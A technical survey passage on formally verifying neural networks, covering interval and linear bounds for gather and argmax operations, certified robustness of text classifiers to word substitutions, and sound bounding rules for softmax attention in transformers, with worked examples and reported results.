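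Backward substitution is exact too. Suppose a later layer computes 2g₁ + g₂ − g₃. The verifier returns each coefficient to the entry it came from, and adds the coefficients where two outputs copied the same entry:

2g₁ + g₂ − g₃ = 2v₃ + v₁ − v₃ = v₁ + v₃

The verification library boundlab implements fixed-index gather as a linear operator whose backward step scatters the coefficients to their sources. It also merges two consecutive gathers into one by looking up the second gather's indices in the first gather's index list.

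IBP still treats the two copies of v₃ as unrelated, as it does with any value that a network uses twice.

### Gather with a perturbed index

If the index can change, the output may be any row that the index can reach. Let K be the candidate set, and let row i lie between lᵢ and uᵢ. Then

lower bound = the smallest lᵢ over all i in K

upper bound = the largest uᵢ over all i in K

If a row has several entries, the verifier does this for each column. The rule is sound because the output always equals one of the candidate rows. It is also the tightest possible interval rule if every candidate can be selected while its value is at either end of its range.

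The result depends heavily on how the verifier passes the candidates from the argmax to the gather. In the running example, the candidates are {1, 3} and the values are (10, −50, 12), so the output is 10 or 12.

A verifier that computes one interval for every value in the network stores the index as the interval [1, 3]. That interval contains 2, so the gather has to allow row 2, and the output bounds become [−50, 12]. The loss of precision comes entirely from how the rows are numbered. If the −50 were in the last row, the candidates would be 1 and 2, and the interval would be exact. Linear bounds on the output as a function of the index would not help, because the interval includes index 2 and row 2 holds −50.

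In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) state this limit for linear relaxation in general. Their method searches for a small set of input features that guarantees a network's prediction while the other features vary. An integer feature can vary over an interval, but if it may be 1 or 4 and not 2 or 3, no interval represents the allowed values exactly. They consider such cases rare in practice because unordered categories are usually one-hot encoded, and the resulting 0-or-1 coordinates suit intervals well.

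One-hot vectors do remove the dependence on the order of the rows, but they introduce a loss of their own. In the example the one-hot vector is (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Bounding each coordinate separately gives z₁ in [0, 1], z₂ = 0 and z₃ in [0, 1]. The output is then

y = 10z₁ − 50·0 + 12z₃

with bounds [0, 22]. The lower end needs z₁ = z₃ = 0, which selects nothing, and the upper end needs z₁ = z₃ = 1, which selects two rows and adds them. The intervals allow both because they leave out the fact that the coordinates sum to 1. This error grows with the distance of the values from zero. If every value were larger by 100, the true outputs would be 110 and 112, and the bounds would be [0, 222].

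| What the verifier passes on | Bounds on the output | What it wrongly allows |
|---|---|---|
| Index interval [1, 3] | [−50, 12] | row 2 |
| One-hot intervals built from the index interval | [−50, 22] | row 2, no row, several rows |
| One-hot intervals built from the candidate set | [0, 22] | no row, both rows |
| Candidate set {1, 3} | [10, 12] | numbers between 10 and 12 |

Of these four, only the candidate set proves that the output is at least 9, and it takes one bit of storage per row.

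Adding the constraint z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = 1 would also repair the one-hot version. The output is then a weighted average of the candidate rows, so it can't go below the smallest or above the largest. Exact solvers routinely include this constraint. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it for the related problem of selecting which segment of a piecewise activation function a neuron is on. Conventionally, each segment has one binary variable, and these variables must sum to 1. The paper instead gives each segment a binary code, so κ segments need only about log₂ κ variables. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers, this halved the number of binary variables and cut the number of linear constraints by 56.3 per cent, without changing any verdict.

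A binary code would be a poor choice for interval bounds, however. If rows 1 to 3 have the codes 00, 01 and 11, and the candidates are rows 1 and 3, their codes differ in both bits. Bounding each bit separately therefore also allows 01, which is row 2. An exact solver avoids this because it gives every bit a definite value and can rule out codes that are not allowed.

Index conventions are another possible source of error. ONNX counts rows from 0 and lets negative indices count from the end, so −1 means the last row. If a computed index can be −1, 0 or 1, a lookup in a three-row table can return any row. A bounding rule that clipped the index to [0, 1] would miss the last row and could certify a false property.

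### The fused selection rule

The candidate rule gives good intervals, but an interval does not record how the output depends on the rest of the network. This matters when the table holds perturbed values, as it does in attention, where earlier layers compute the value vectors.

A linear relaxation can keep some of that dependence. With candidates 1 and 3, the selected value is z₁v₁ + z₃v₃. Since z₁ = 1 − z₃, this becomes

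y = v₁ + z₃(v₃ − v₁)

Only one weight remains, so the relaxation no longer allows neither row or both rows to be selected. For the constants 10 and 12 it gives y = 10 + 2z₃, which lies in [10, 12] even if the only known bounds on z₃ are 0 and 1. This is the fused selection rule for two candidates, which bounds the whole chain from scores to selected value in one step, replacing separate rules for the argmax, the one-hot vector and the product.

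The scores come in through z₃. The relaxation of the step function gave a weight of at least d/2 on position 1, where d = s₁ − s₃, so z₃ is at most 1 − d/2 and

y ≤ 10 + 2(1 − d/2) = 12 − d

At the original scores, d is 0.6, so this line gives an upper bound of 11.4. The candidate rule gives 12 at those scores, because its bound is the same everywhere in the input set.

When v₁ and v₃ vary, the term z₃(v₃ − v₁) is a product of two perturbed quantities, so the verifier bounds it with the McCormick envelopes from the multiplication rule. Each of them holds because a product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Write z for z₃ and D for v₃ − v₁, with z in [0, 1] and D in [L, U]. Then z(D − L) ≥ 0, for instance, gives zD ≥ Lz, and the full set is

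zD ≥ Lz and zD ≥ D − U(1 − z)

zD ≤ Uz and zD ≤ D − L(1 − z)

Adding v₁ to each gives the bounds on the selected value:

y ≥ v₁ + Lz and y ≥ v₃ − U(1 − z)

y ≤ v₁ + Uz and y ≤ v₃ − L(1 − z)

At z = 0 the first bound in each pair equals v₁, and at z = 1 the second equals v₃, so the four inequalities are exact whenever z is 0 or 1. They are loose only for fractional z, which hard selection never produces. The error therefore disappears once the verifier splits on which row is selected.

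The advantage over intervals is largest when the two values move together. Suppose that both depend on the same quantity t, which lies in [−5, 5]:

v₁ = 10 + t and v₃ = 12 + t

Their intervals are [5, 15] and [7, 17], but their difference is always 2. If the verifier bounds D by backward substitution, t cancels, L and U are both 2, and the fused rule becomes y = 10 + t + 2z. If a later layer subtracts v₁ from the selected value, t cancels again.

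| Method | Bounds on y − v₁ |
|---|---|
| Candidate rule with intervals | [−10, 12] |
| Fused rule, D bounded by subtracting the intervals | [−8, 10] |
| Fused rule, D bounded by backward substitution | [0, 2] |

The second row uses the better of the two McCormick lines on each side. It is nearly as loose as the first because subtracting the intervals only bounds D to [−8, 12]. Most of the gain therefore comes from bounding the difference between the values directly, just as bounding the difference between two scores removed false candidates from the argmax.

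Relaxing the products separately gives much looser bounds on the same example. A verifier that treats the weights in z₁v₁ and z₃v₃ as independent gets [0, 32] for y, whose true range is [5, 17].

With more than two candidates, the verifier can pick one candidate r as a reference and write the selected value as vᵣ plus a sum of terms zᵢ(vᵢ − vᵣ). Bounding each term separately can still give a loose bound, because it allows several weights zᵢ to be 1 at once. If three candidates hold 10, 11 and 12 and the first is the reference, the upper bound is 10 + 1 + 2 = 13. Adding the constraint that the weights sum to at most 1 lowers it to 12.

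A verifier can also leave out the weights altogether. The selected value equals some candidate vᵢ, and vᵢ is at most vᵣ + Uᵢ, where Uᵢ is the upper bound on vᵢ − vᵣ. Therefore

y ≤ vᵣ + the largest Uᵢ over all candidates, counting 0 for r itself

and the lower bound has the same form, with the smallest Lᵢ. In the example this gives [10, 12]. It keeps whatever the values have in common, but it gives up the link to the scores, so it can't express that row 3 wins only when its score is high enough.

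Rows with several entries raise a further issue, since all the entries have to come from the same row. Suppose the two candidate rows are (10, 1) and (12, 0). Bounding each column separately gives [10, 12] and [0, 1], which admits (12, 1), a mixture of the two rows. If both columns share the weight z, then

y₁ = 10 + 2z and y₂ = 1 − z

and a later neuron that computes y₁ + 2y₂ gets exactly 12. From the column intervals alone, its bounds are [10, 14].

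### Word substitutions

A language model's first operation is a gather. Each token is an index into an embedding table, and the model reads the vector stored in that row for each token in its input. To verify that a text classifier gives the same answer when synonyms replace words in its input, a verifier has to bound this gather. The property being verified supplies the candidate set by listing the words allowed at each position, including the original.

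There are usually far too many combinations to try them all. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report a median of 10³¹ variants per movie review in the IMDB dataset. They allowed up to eight substitutes per word, taken from its nearest neighbours in a vector space built to keep antonyms apart, and used a language model to reject substitutes that made the text much less likely.

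Giving every word and its neighbours the same vector would make the classifier robust by construction, but Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours connect too many words for this to work. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 would share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Their verifier applies the candidate rule to each column of the embedding table. For every coordinate, it takes the smallest and largest values among the allowed words, which gives the smallest box around their vectors. It then runs IBP from that box. This is sound, but the box mixes coordinates of different words, just as the column intervals mixed the rows (10, 1) and (12, 0) and gave the later neuron [10, 14] instead of 12.

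To reduce this error, Jia and colleagues put a small trainable layer directly after the embedding table and compute the box after that layer. The layer processes each word separately, so the verifier can compute its output for every allowed word and then take the smallest and largest values. In the example with two rows, the neuron's interval would shrink to the single number 12. The verifier can't compute the box any later because the next layers combine different words, and there are too many combinations to enumerate. Training also encourages the layer to arrange the word vectors so that a box fits them well. Without the layer, or with the box computed before it, their convolutional network reached at most 52.2 per cent certified accuracy on the development data.

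Certified accuracy is the share of test examples for which the verifier proves that the answer stays correct under every allowed substitution. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Accuracy against an attack is an upper bound, since an attack can miss a harmful combination. For the convolutional network on IMDB, Jia and colleagues report these percentages:

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
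|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With randomly substituted words added to the data | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Minimizing the IBP bound on the error | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The third model's true robust accuracy must lie between 74.2 and 75.0 per cent, but the second model's could be anywhere from 0.3 to 35.2 per cent. The contrast is sharper on SNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can decide if one sentence follows from another. An attention-based model trained with substituted words kept 70.8 per cent accuracy under attack, but IBP certified only 1.4 per cent. The same architecture reached 72.4 per cent certified accuracy when trained on the IBP bound. The box around the embeddings is therefore useful mainly for models trained with it.

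This training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89 to 81 per cent, and each pass over the data took two to four times as long. Certifying a thousand reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over 3 hours on the same reviews.

### A budget of substitutions

The box lets every word change at once. Often the property allows only a few changes, say up to δ, and the box then covers far more than it needs to. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) replaces the box with a simplex, the set of all weighted averages of a list of corner points.

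The corners are the original sentence x₀ and, for each possible single substitution, the point

x₀ + δ(p − x₀)

where p is the sentence with that one substitution. Every corner except x₀ therefore makes a single change but exaggerates it by a factor of δ. To see why the simplex covers all allowed sentences, take δ = 2 and two substitutions that change the vectors by a and b. The sentence with both changes is x₀ + a + b, which is the midpoint between x₀ + 2a and x₀ + 2b. To bound the first layer, the verifier passes each corner through it and takes the smallest and largest result for each neuron. From there on it uses ordinary IBP.

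Suppose that in a ten-word sentence, one substitution can raise a first-layer neuron's pre-activation value by up to 3 at the first word, 2 at the second and 1 at each of the other eight. With a budget of two substitutions, the largest possible increase is 3 + 2 = 5. The simplex gives a bound of 2 × 3 = 6, while the box gives at least 13 because it adds up the changes at all ten words.

Huang and colleagues used test sets small enough to check many cases exhaustively. For a sentiment classifier that reads characters, with up to three keyboard typos per sentence, the largest set had 1,436,026 variants. The exhaustive check gave the true robust accuracy, which accuracy under attack can greatly overstate. A model trained on adversarial examples kept 74.9 per cent accuracy against the attack used in its training, but 25.8 per cent when all variants were checked. The model trained on IBP bounds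 scored 73.1 per cent on both measures and 74.2 per cent on unchanged sentences. IBP certified nearly as many sentences for this model as the exhaustive check did, using two passes through the network per sentence.

For models without such training, the bounds were again very loose. Huang and colleagues suspected that the allowed substitutes were too far apart in the embedding space, which makes the simplex large. Embeddings that place synonyms closer together raised the share of sentences that IBP could verify by up to 33.2 per cent, with the largest gain for a normally trained model. The networks had only a few layers, and Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen with depth.

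The example with ten words still leaves a gap between 6 and 5, and linear relaxation can close it. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extended linear relaxation to general computation graphs and applied it to this problem. Backward substitution gives a lower bound on the output that is linear in the embeddings, with a constant plus one contribution from each word. The verifier must then find the allowed sentence that minimizes this sum.

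Let cᵢ be the contribution of the original word at position i, and mᵢ the smallest contribution among its substitutes. Let g(i, j) be the lowest possible sum over the first i words when exactly j of them have changed. Word i either stays or changes, so

g(i, j) = the smaller of g(i − 1, j) + cᵢ and g(i − 1, j − 1) + mᵢ

The verifier starts from the constant, fills in the table word by word and takes the smallest final entry with j at most δ. This dynamic program takes a number of steps proportional to the sentence length times the budget δ. Because the contributions add up, replacing the δ words with the largest drops cᵢ − mᵢ gives the same answer.

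Suppose the lower bound on the classifier's margin is 4 for the original sentence, and the largest drops are 2.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. One substitution leaves a margin of at least 1.5 and two leave at least 0.3, so the verifier certifies a budget of two. Three could lower the bound to −0.6, so the verifier returns "unknown" for a budget of three.

In this step, the verifier evaluates the linear bound at the actual embedding of each allowed word, so it needs no box. For example, if a one-hot token has coefficients (10, −50, 12) and only tokens 1 and 3 are allowed, the smallest contribution is 10. This is the candidate rule again, whereas independent intervals for the one-hot entries would give 0. The step is exact only for the linear bound, and that bound depends on intermediate ranges inside the network, which may come from a looser method such as IBP.

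The results for a transformer that classifies the sentiment of movie-review sentences show where the budget matters. The figures are percentages of test sentences verified. The robust training allowed up to six substitutions.

| Training and verifier | No substitution | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, IBP | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Standard, linear relaxation | 82.0 | 65.0 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
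| Robust, IBP | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Robust, IBP inside and linear relaxation at the end | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

The IBP figures do not change with the budget, as expected, because the box allows every word to change at once. For the standard model, linear relaxation raises the result from almost nothing to 65 per cent for one substitution. After robust training, this tighter method adds less than one point. The gain for standard models also depends on the architecture, since the same relaxation verified nothing on a recurrent network with standard training.

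These results date from 2019 and 2020, so they are better evidence for how the encodings compare than for how far certification can reach today. They cover only word substitutions. Inserting or deleting a word shifts every later position, so a separate set of allowed words at each position can't represent the change. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids bounding the gather. It applies random word substitutions to the input many times and combines the model's answers. It then uses the statistics of those answers to derive a guarantee that no allowed substitution changes the combined prediction. The method only needs to query the model, so it works for any architecture. The paper reports the first certification, with useful accuracy, of a model as large as BERT, a widely used language model. The guarantee covers only the combined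 prediction, so an allowed substitution may still change the answer from a single run of the underlying model.

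## Softmax attention, which current verifiers can bound

The transformer in the word-substitution results used softmax attention. Verifiers have been able to bound it since 2020 because it consists of a few continuous operations, each with a sound bounding rule. An attention head multiplies a query by each key to get the scores sⱼ, turns these into weights pⱼ with softmax, and uses the weights to average the values vⱼ. A verifier therefore needs rules for products of two perturbed quantities, for the exponential, and for division. Each rule is simple, but the bounds get looser as the verifier chains the rules. Most later work tries to tighten them by bounding several operations together.

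### Products of queries and keys

Both the query and the keys depend on the input, so each score is a sum of products in which both factors vary. Shi, Zhang and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers (*Robustness Verification for Transformers*, 2020). For each product xy, they use one of the two McCormick lower bounds and one of the two upper bounds. They prove that no other bounding plane leaves a smaller volume between itself and the surface xy over the allowed ranges of x and y. However, the unused bound in each pair leaves the same volume and may be better for a particular query and key.

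A linear lower bound on a product can be looser than the one from plain interval multiplication. Suppose that a position attends to itself, and that one entry of its query and the matching entry of its key both equal x, which lies in [−1, 1]. Their product is x², which is never negative. The linear lower bound that Shi and colleagues use becomes −2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = 1. The other linear lower bound, which they do not use, becomes 2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = −1. Interval multiplication gives a lower bound of −1.

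### Exponentials and division

The exponential function is convex, so over a score interval [l, u] the straight line between its endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below it. Shi and colleagues would prefer the tangent at the interval's midpoint, but softmax divides by a sum of exponentials, and a lower line that fell below zero could make the result unbounded. They therefore place the tangent point below l + 1, which keeps the line positive over the interval.

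This makes the lower bound much looser on wide intervals. For a score in [0, 4], the tangent touches the curve at about 0.99. At a score of 4, the tangent gives about 10.8, while exp(4) is about 54.6.

To divide by the sum of exponentials, the verifier bounds the reciprocal 1/z. This also curves upwards for positive z, so the line between its endpoints bounds it from above and a tangent bounds it from below. The verifier then uses the product rule twice, first to multiply the reciprocal by exp(sⱼ), which gives pⱼ, and then to multiply pⱼ by vⱼ. The output bounds therefore rely on five relaxations: the query-key product, the exponential, the reciprocal and these last two products.

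Shi and colleagues tested these rules on sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, four attention heads and vectors of length 256, trained on Yelp reviews and on SST, a set of movie-review sentences. The perturbation moves the embedding of one word by up to ε, and the verifier searches for the largest ε at which it can prove the prediction stays the same. The table gives the average of this largest ε, the certified radius, in Euclidean distance. Its last column gives the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the prediction, so no sound verifier could certify a larger radius.

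| Data and layers | IBP | Shi and colleagues | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each additional layer shrinks the IBP radius by a factor of about 300 to 1,400, which makes IBP useless for these normally trained models. Linear relaxation does far better but also weakens with depth. On Yelp, its radius falls from 48 per cent of the distance to the nearest harmful word in the one-layer model to 7 per cent in the three-layer model. The harmful words are hardly any closer in the deeper models, so most of that decline probably comes from the verifier.

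The figures average only ten sentences per model. Shi and colleagues also removed the variance term from layer normalization, the step that rescales each position's vector, because the term loosened the bounds. Accuracy stayed about the same without it. They considered large pretrained models such as BERT too hard to verify tightly at the time.

Attention also makes backward substitution slow, because every output position depends on every input position and the verifier has to track all pairs. Shi and colleagues instead carry linear bounds forward through the attention layers, written in terms of the perturbed words, and use backward substitution elsewhere. On models a quarter as wide, their method took 24 to 27 seconds, while backward substitution throughout took 140 to 181 seconds and gave almost the same radii. Carrying all bounds forward took 12 to 15 seconds but gave radii up to about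 40 per cent smaller.

### Bounding a whole softmax weight

Softmax weights can be written in another form, by dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(sᵢ):

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(sⱼ − sᵢ) over all j ≠ i)

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues used this form in their verifier DeepT (*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, 2021). DeepT represents values by zonotopes, in which each value is a linear expression in a shared set of bounded unknowns, so values that depend on the same unknown stay linked. Wei, Wu and colleagues note in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) that the rewritten form saves a multiplication, and that DeepT also constrains the weights to sum to 1, which Shi and colleagues did not do.

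The running example shows how much each of these steps helps. Its scores lie in [2, 3], [0, 1] and [1, 2.5], and its values are 10, −50 and 12.

| How the verifier bounds softmax | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|
| Intervals for exponentials, sum and division separately | [−9.2, 29.8] |
| Exact interval for each weight | [−6.0, 14.0] |
| The same intervals, with weights that sum to 1 | [−2.5, 9.4] |
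| Exact range of the whole weighted average | [−2.3, 8.9] |

In the first row, the verifier's upper bound on p₁ is 1.8 because it divides the largest possible exp(s₁) by a sum that contains the smallest possible exp(s₁). In the rewritten form, each score difference appears only once, so intervals give the exact range of each weight, about [0.33, 0.84], [0.03, 0.21] and [0.11, 0.59]. These ranges still allow all the weights to be large at once, so the upper bound on the output is 14 although no value exceeds 12. Constraining the weights to sum to 1 removes nearly all of the remaining error.

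The intervals in the table do not show how the weights depend on the input. A verifier needs linear bounds to capture that dependence. Earlier verifiers bounded each step of the softmax with a line and combined the lines, so every step added error. Wei and colleagues combine curved bounds first, then take a single tangent plane to the result as the linear bound.

For the lower bound, they replace each exponential in the denominator with the line between its endpoints, which gives a linear expression C such that pᵢ ≥ 1/C. Because 1/C curves upwards, a tangent plane to it lies below it and is also a sound lower bound on pᵢ. For the upper bound, they write pᵢ as exp(−log S), where S is the denominator in the rewritten form, and replace the outer exponential with the line between its endpoints. The resulting upper bound curves downwards because −log S does, so a tangent plane to it lies above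 it and is also a sound upper bound on pᵢ.

Another variant first subtracts the score most likely to be the largest from all the others. This makes most of the exponents negative, and the exponential is flatter for negative inputs, so a straight line fits it better.

They tested these tangent planes in CROWN-style bound propagation on three attention networks for handwritten digits, using 500 test images per network. Every pixel could change by a few of the 256 brightness levels. The table gives the percentage of images certified.

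| Network and its accuracy | Pixel change | Earlier linear bounds | Best of the new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 89.2 | 4 levels | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| Medium, 98.2 | 5 levels | 30.0 | 71.6 |
| Large, 99 | 5 levels | 13.0 | 41.2 |
| Large, 99 | 6 levels | 1.6 | 11.6 |

The gain was much smaller on a transformer for movie-review sentences, where the embeddings were perturbed. At the largest radius, the share of inputs certified rose from 26.4 to 28.2 per cent, and at the two smallest radii all methods gave the same result. Tighter softmax bounds evidently help only when the verifier loses the most precision at the softmax.

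The curved bounds are tighter still, but bound propagation needs linear ones. Wei and colleagues tried the curved bounds with a general-purpose convex solver on a related task, bounding how good a classifier's uncertainty estimates remain under perturbation. The solver took about 92 seconds per digit image, compared with 11 seconds for linear bounds.

### The endpoint rule

When the values are fixed and the only information about the scores is an interval for each, a verifier can compute the exact range of the output. Let y be the output p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ. A small increase in sᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other weight pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. The output therefore changes at the rate

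pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)vᵢ − (the sum of pᵢpⱼvⱼ over all j ≠ i) = pᵢ(vᵢ − y)

This is positive if vᵢ is above the current average and negative if it is below. The average moves as sᵢ rises, but it can't cross vᵢ. To see this, let r be the weighted average of all the other values, which does not depend on sᵢ. Then y is a mixture of vᵢ and r, and

vᵢ − y = (1 − pᵢ)(vᵢ − r)

The sign of vᵢ − r stays the same while only sᵢ changes, so the output is monotonic in sᵢ over its whole interval. A verifier can therefore take any set of scores and move each one in turn to an endpoint of its interval without lowering the output. This means the output reaches its maximum with every score at an endpoint, and the same argument works for the minimum.

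In the running example, the output has a maximum of about 8.9, at scores (3, 0, 2.5), and a minimum of about −2.3, at scores (2, 1, 1).

Trying every combination of endpoints would take 2ⁿ evaluations. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that n + 1 are enough. The reason is easiest to see by asking whether the output can exceed some number r. Since the denominator of softmax is positive, the output exceeds r exactly when

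exp(s₁)(v₁ − r) + … + exp(sₙ)(vₙ − r) > 0

Each term contains only one score, so the sum is largest when every position with a value above r has its highest score and every position with a value below r has its lowest. For r = 9, the largest possible sum in the example is about 20.1 × 1 − 1 × 59 + 12.2 × 3 ≈ −2.4. This is negative, so the output never reaches 9.

The combination that gives the largest output therefore assigns high scores to the positions with the largest values and low scores to the rest. The verifier sorts the positions by value, tries every place to divide the sorted list, and keeps the largest output. No sound rule with the same information can give a tighter bound, because some combination of scores in the intervals produces that output.

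If the values vary too, the verifier uses their lower bounds to compute a lower bound on the output, which is sound because softmax weights are never negative. Inside a larger network, backward substitution first reduces everything after the attention layer to a linear bound, which supplies the number used in place of vⱼ at each position. Rezazadeh and Davoodi call the resulting verifier Vertex-CROWN.

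The main tests of Vertex-CROWN use small attention models that read an image as 16 or 49 patches. One task was to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 and 1, with each pixel changing by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vertex-CROWN raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent with 16 patches, and from 46.5 to 92.5 per cent with 49. For classifying all ten digits, the certified share at the same perturbation was much lower, rising from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent.

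They also compared it with stronger verifiers on 24 very small problems, with four positions and vectors of length 32:

| Verifier | Certified (per cent) | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 8.3 | 0.19 |
| α-CROWN, which tunes the relaxation slopes | 25.0 | 1.75 |
| Branch and bound, limited to 600 seconds | 29.2 | 395 |
| Vertex-CROWN | 50.0 | 0.04 |

Branch and bound would overtake any fixed relaxation if it had enough time, so this result concerns speed more than what each method can prove in principle. On a multi-head block with a skip connection around the attention layer, α-CROWN certified more at the smaller of two perturbations, 41.0 per cent against 33.7.

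For complete transformer blocks, where a ReLU network follows the attention, Rezazadeh and Davoodi compute both the CROWN bound and their own and keep the better one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this raised certified accuracy from 5.6 to 14.0 per cent at a pixel change of 0.02. In a similar test on digits, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone. The endpoint rule took only 0.0002 seconds of this, and bounding the scores, the values and the later layers took nearly all the rest.

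All these models have a single block and no layer normalization, so the results provide little evidence about deep transformers. But they show that even an exact softmax rule leaves much unproved. In a small single-row test, the bound was still 0.205 too low after exact softmax optimization. Bounding the values separately caused 0.157 of this gap, and letting the scores vary independently caused the other 0.048.

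### Keeping queries, keys and values together

One way to reduce the remaining error is to choose better bounds for the products. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from the two lower McCormick bounds, L₁ and L₂. The product is at least as large as both, and the larger of the two is

L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁)

Verifiers already know how to bound a ReLU from below by αz, with any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting this gives

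xy ≥ (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂

A slope of 0 gives the bound that Shi and colleagues use. For x², each bound alone falls to −3, while a slope of 0.5 cancels the x terms and gives −1. The true minimum is 0, so mixing the two bounds removes most of the error but not all of it.

Liu and colleagues choose α in two ways. Their rule-based version uses whichever of L₁ and L₂ leaves the smaller area in the ReLU relaxation. Their optimized version tunes every α by gradient descent and stops once the lower bound on the classifier's margin becomes positive.

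They tested both on sentiment classifiers with one, two, three and six layers, each with eight heads and vectors of length 512, and on TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers. As in the experiments of Shi and colleagues, they perturbed one word's embedding and measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates. They ran 140 verification tasks on each of ten models.

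With one layer, the new bounds certified about the same radius as the earlier method on SST and a slightly larger one on Yelp. With six layers, the radius was up to 1.8 times as large for the rule-based version and up to 3.6 times as large for the optimized one. For TinyBERT, it was up to about 2.7 times as large. These figures are the largest gains on individual tasks, not averages. The rule-based version sometimes did worse than the baseline, and the optimized version did worse on one task.

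Tuning also takes much longer. The table gives average times in seconds for finding the certified radius on SST.

| Model | Shi and colleagues | Rule-based | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger radius in embedding space does not necessarily cover more sentences. The ball around a word's embedding may contain few real words, so a certificate may mostly cover vectors that no text can produce.

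*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) argues that attention is hard to verify because of the query-key product, not softmax. If the query varies and the tokens range over boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens. Once the scores can move by a constant amount, even approximating the worst case well is hard.

The problem is easy when the query is fixed, for the same reason that the endpoint rule works. To test whether the output can exceed r, the verifier again maximizes a sum of terms exp(sⱼ)(vⱼ − r). Each score and value now depend only on the token at position j, so the verifier can maximize each term separately by finding the worst token for that position. Unlike the endpoint rule, this method preserves the link between a token's score and its value.

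The same idea also solves the problem exactly for finite lists of token substitutions, even when the query varies. The verifier tries each allowed token at the query position and, for each one, picks the worst token at every other position separately. With eight positions and eight allowed tokens at each, it checks about 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 terms for each value of r, instead of about 16.8 million combinations. The result covers one attention head that reads the tokens directly. In later layers, a position's vector depends on several tokens, so the verifier can no longer choose the worst token at each position separately.

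When perturbations are continuous and the query varies, Ataei replaces the products of unknowns with new variables collected in a matrix. This matrix must be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of true products is. The constraint keeps the products consistent with one another, whereas bound propagation treats each product separately. A conic solver then solves the resulting problem, and it can also represent the lower side of the exponential without approximating it by lines.

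Ataei proves that this certificate's error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, so halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter but only halves the change in the output. The error of interval bounds is proportional to the radius, so they overestimate the change by a roughly fixed fraction however small the perturbation is. According to Ataei, nobody has established the rate for linear bound propagation through attention.

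Part of the looseness is unavoidable for any method that bounds one operation at a time. For example, suppose two operations contribute x² and y² to the output, and the inputs satisfy x² + y² ≤ 1. Each contribution can reach 1, so the separate bounds add up to 2, although the sum never exceeds 1. Ataei shows that bound propagation is loose in this way on the curved part of the function, whatever slopes it uses.

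The tests cover all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a trained 12-layer language model from 2019. Each test perturbs the normalized tokens that a head takes as input, and the certificate bounds the head's output in one chosen direction. This bound was tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. GPT-2 small is much larger than the models in the other experiments, but each certificate covers only one head, so it does not prove anything about the model's final predictions.

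### From a softmax certificate to the hard model

Tools can verify softmax attention, but a property proved for a soft version of a model may not hold for the hard version. In the running example, softmax attention returns between −2.3 and 8.9 over the given score intervals, while hard attention returns 10 or 12. The soft head therefore satisfies the property "the output is below 9" for every input, and the hard head violates it for every input.

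The two heads become similar when one score is clearly highest and the temperature is low. Softmax with temperature t divides every score by t before taking exponentials. Suppose that the winning score exceeds every other score by at least g. Each losing position's weight is then at most exp(−g/t) times the winner's weight, which is at most 1. With n positions, the total weight off the winner is at most

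(n − 1)exp(−g/t)

The constant lower bound on a softmax weight in Wei and colleagues gives a slightly sharper version, in which the winner's weight is at least 1/(1 + (n − 1)exp(−g/t)). For eight positions and a temperature of 0.1, the two bounds are:

| Margin g | Simple bound on the weight off the winner | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.72 |

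At a margin of 0.1, the simple bound adds nothing to the fact that the weights sum to 1, and the sharper bound still allows most of the weight to be on the wrong positions.

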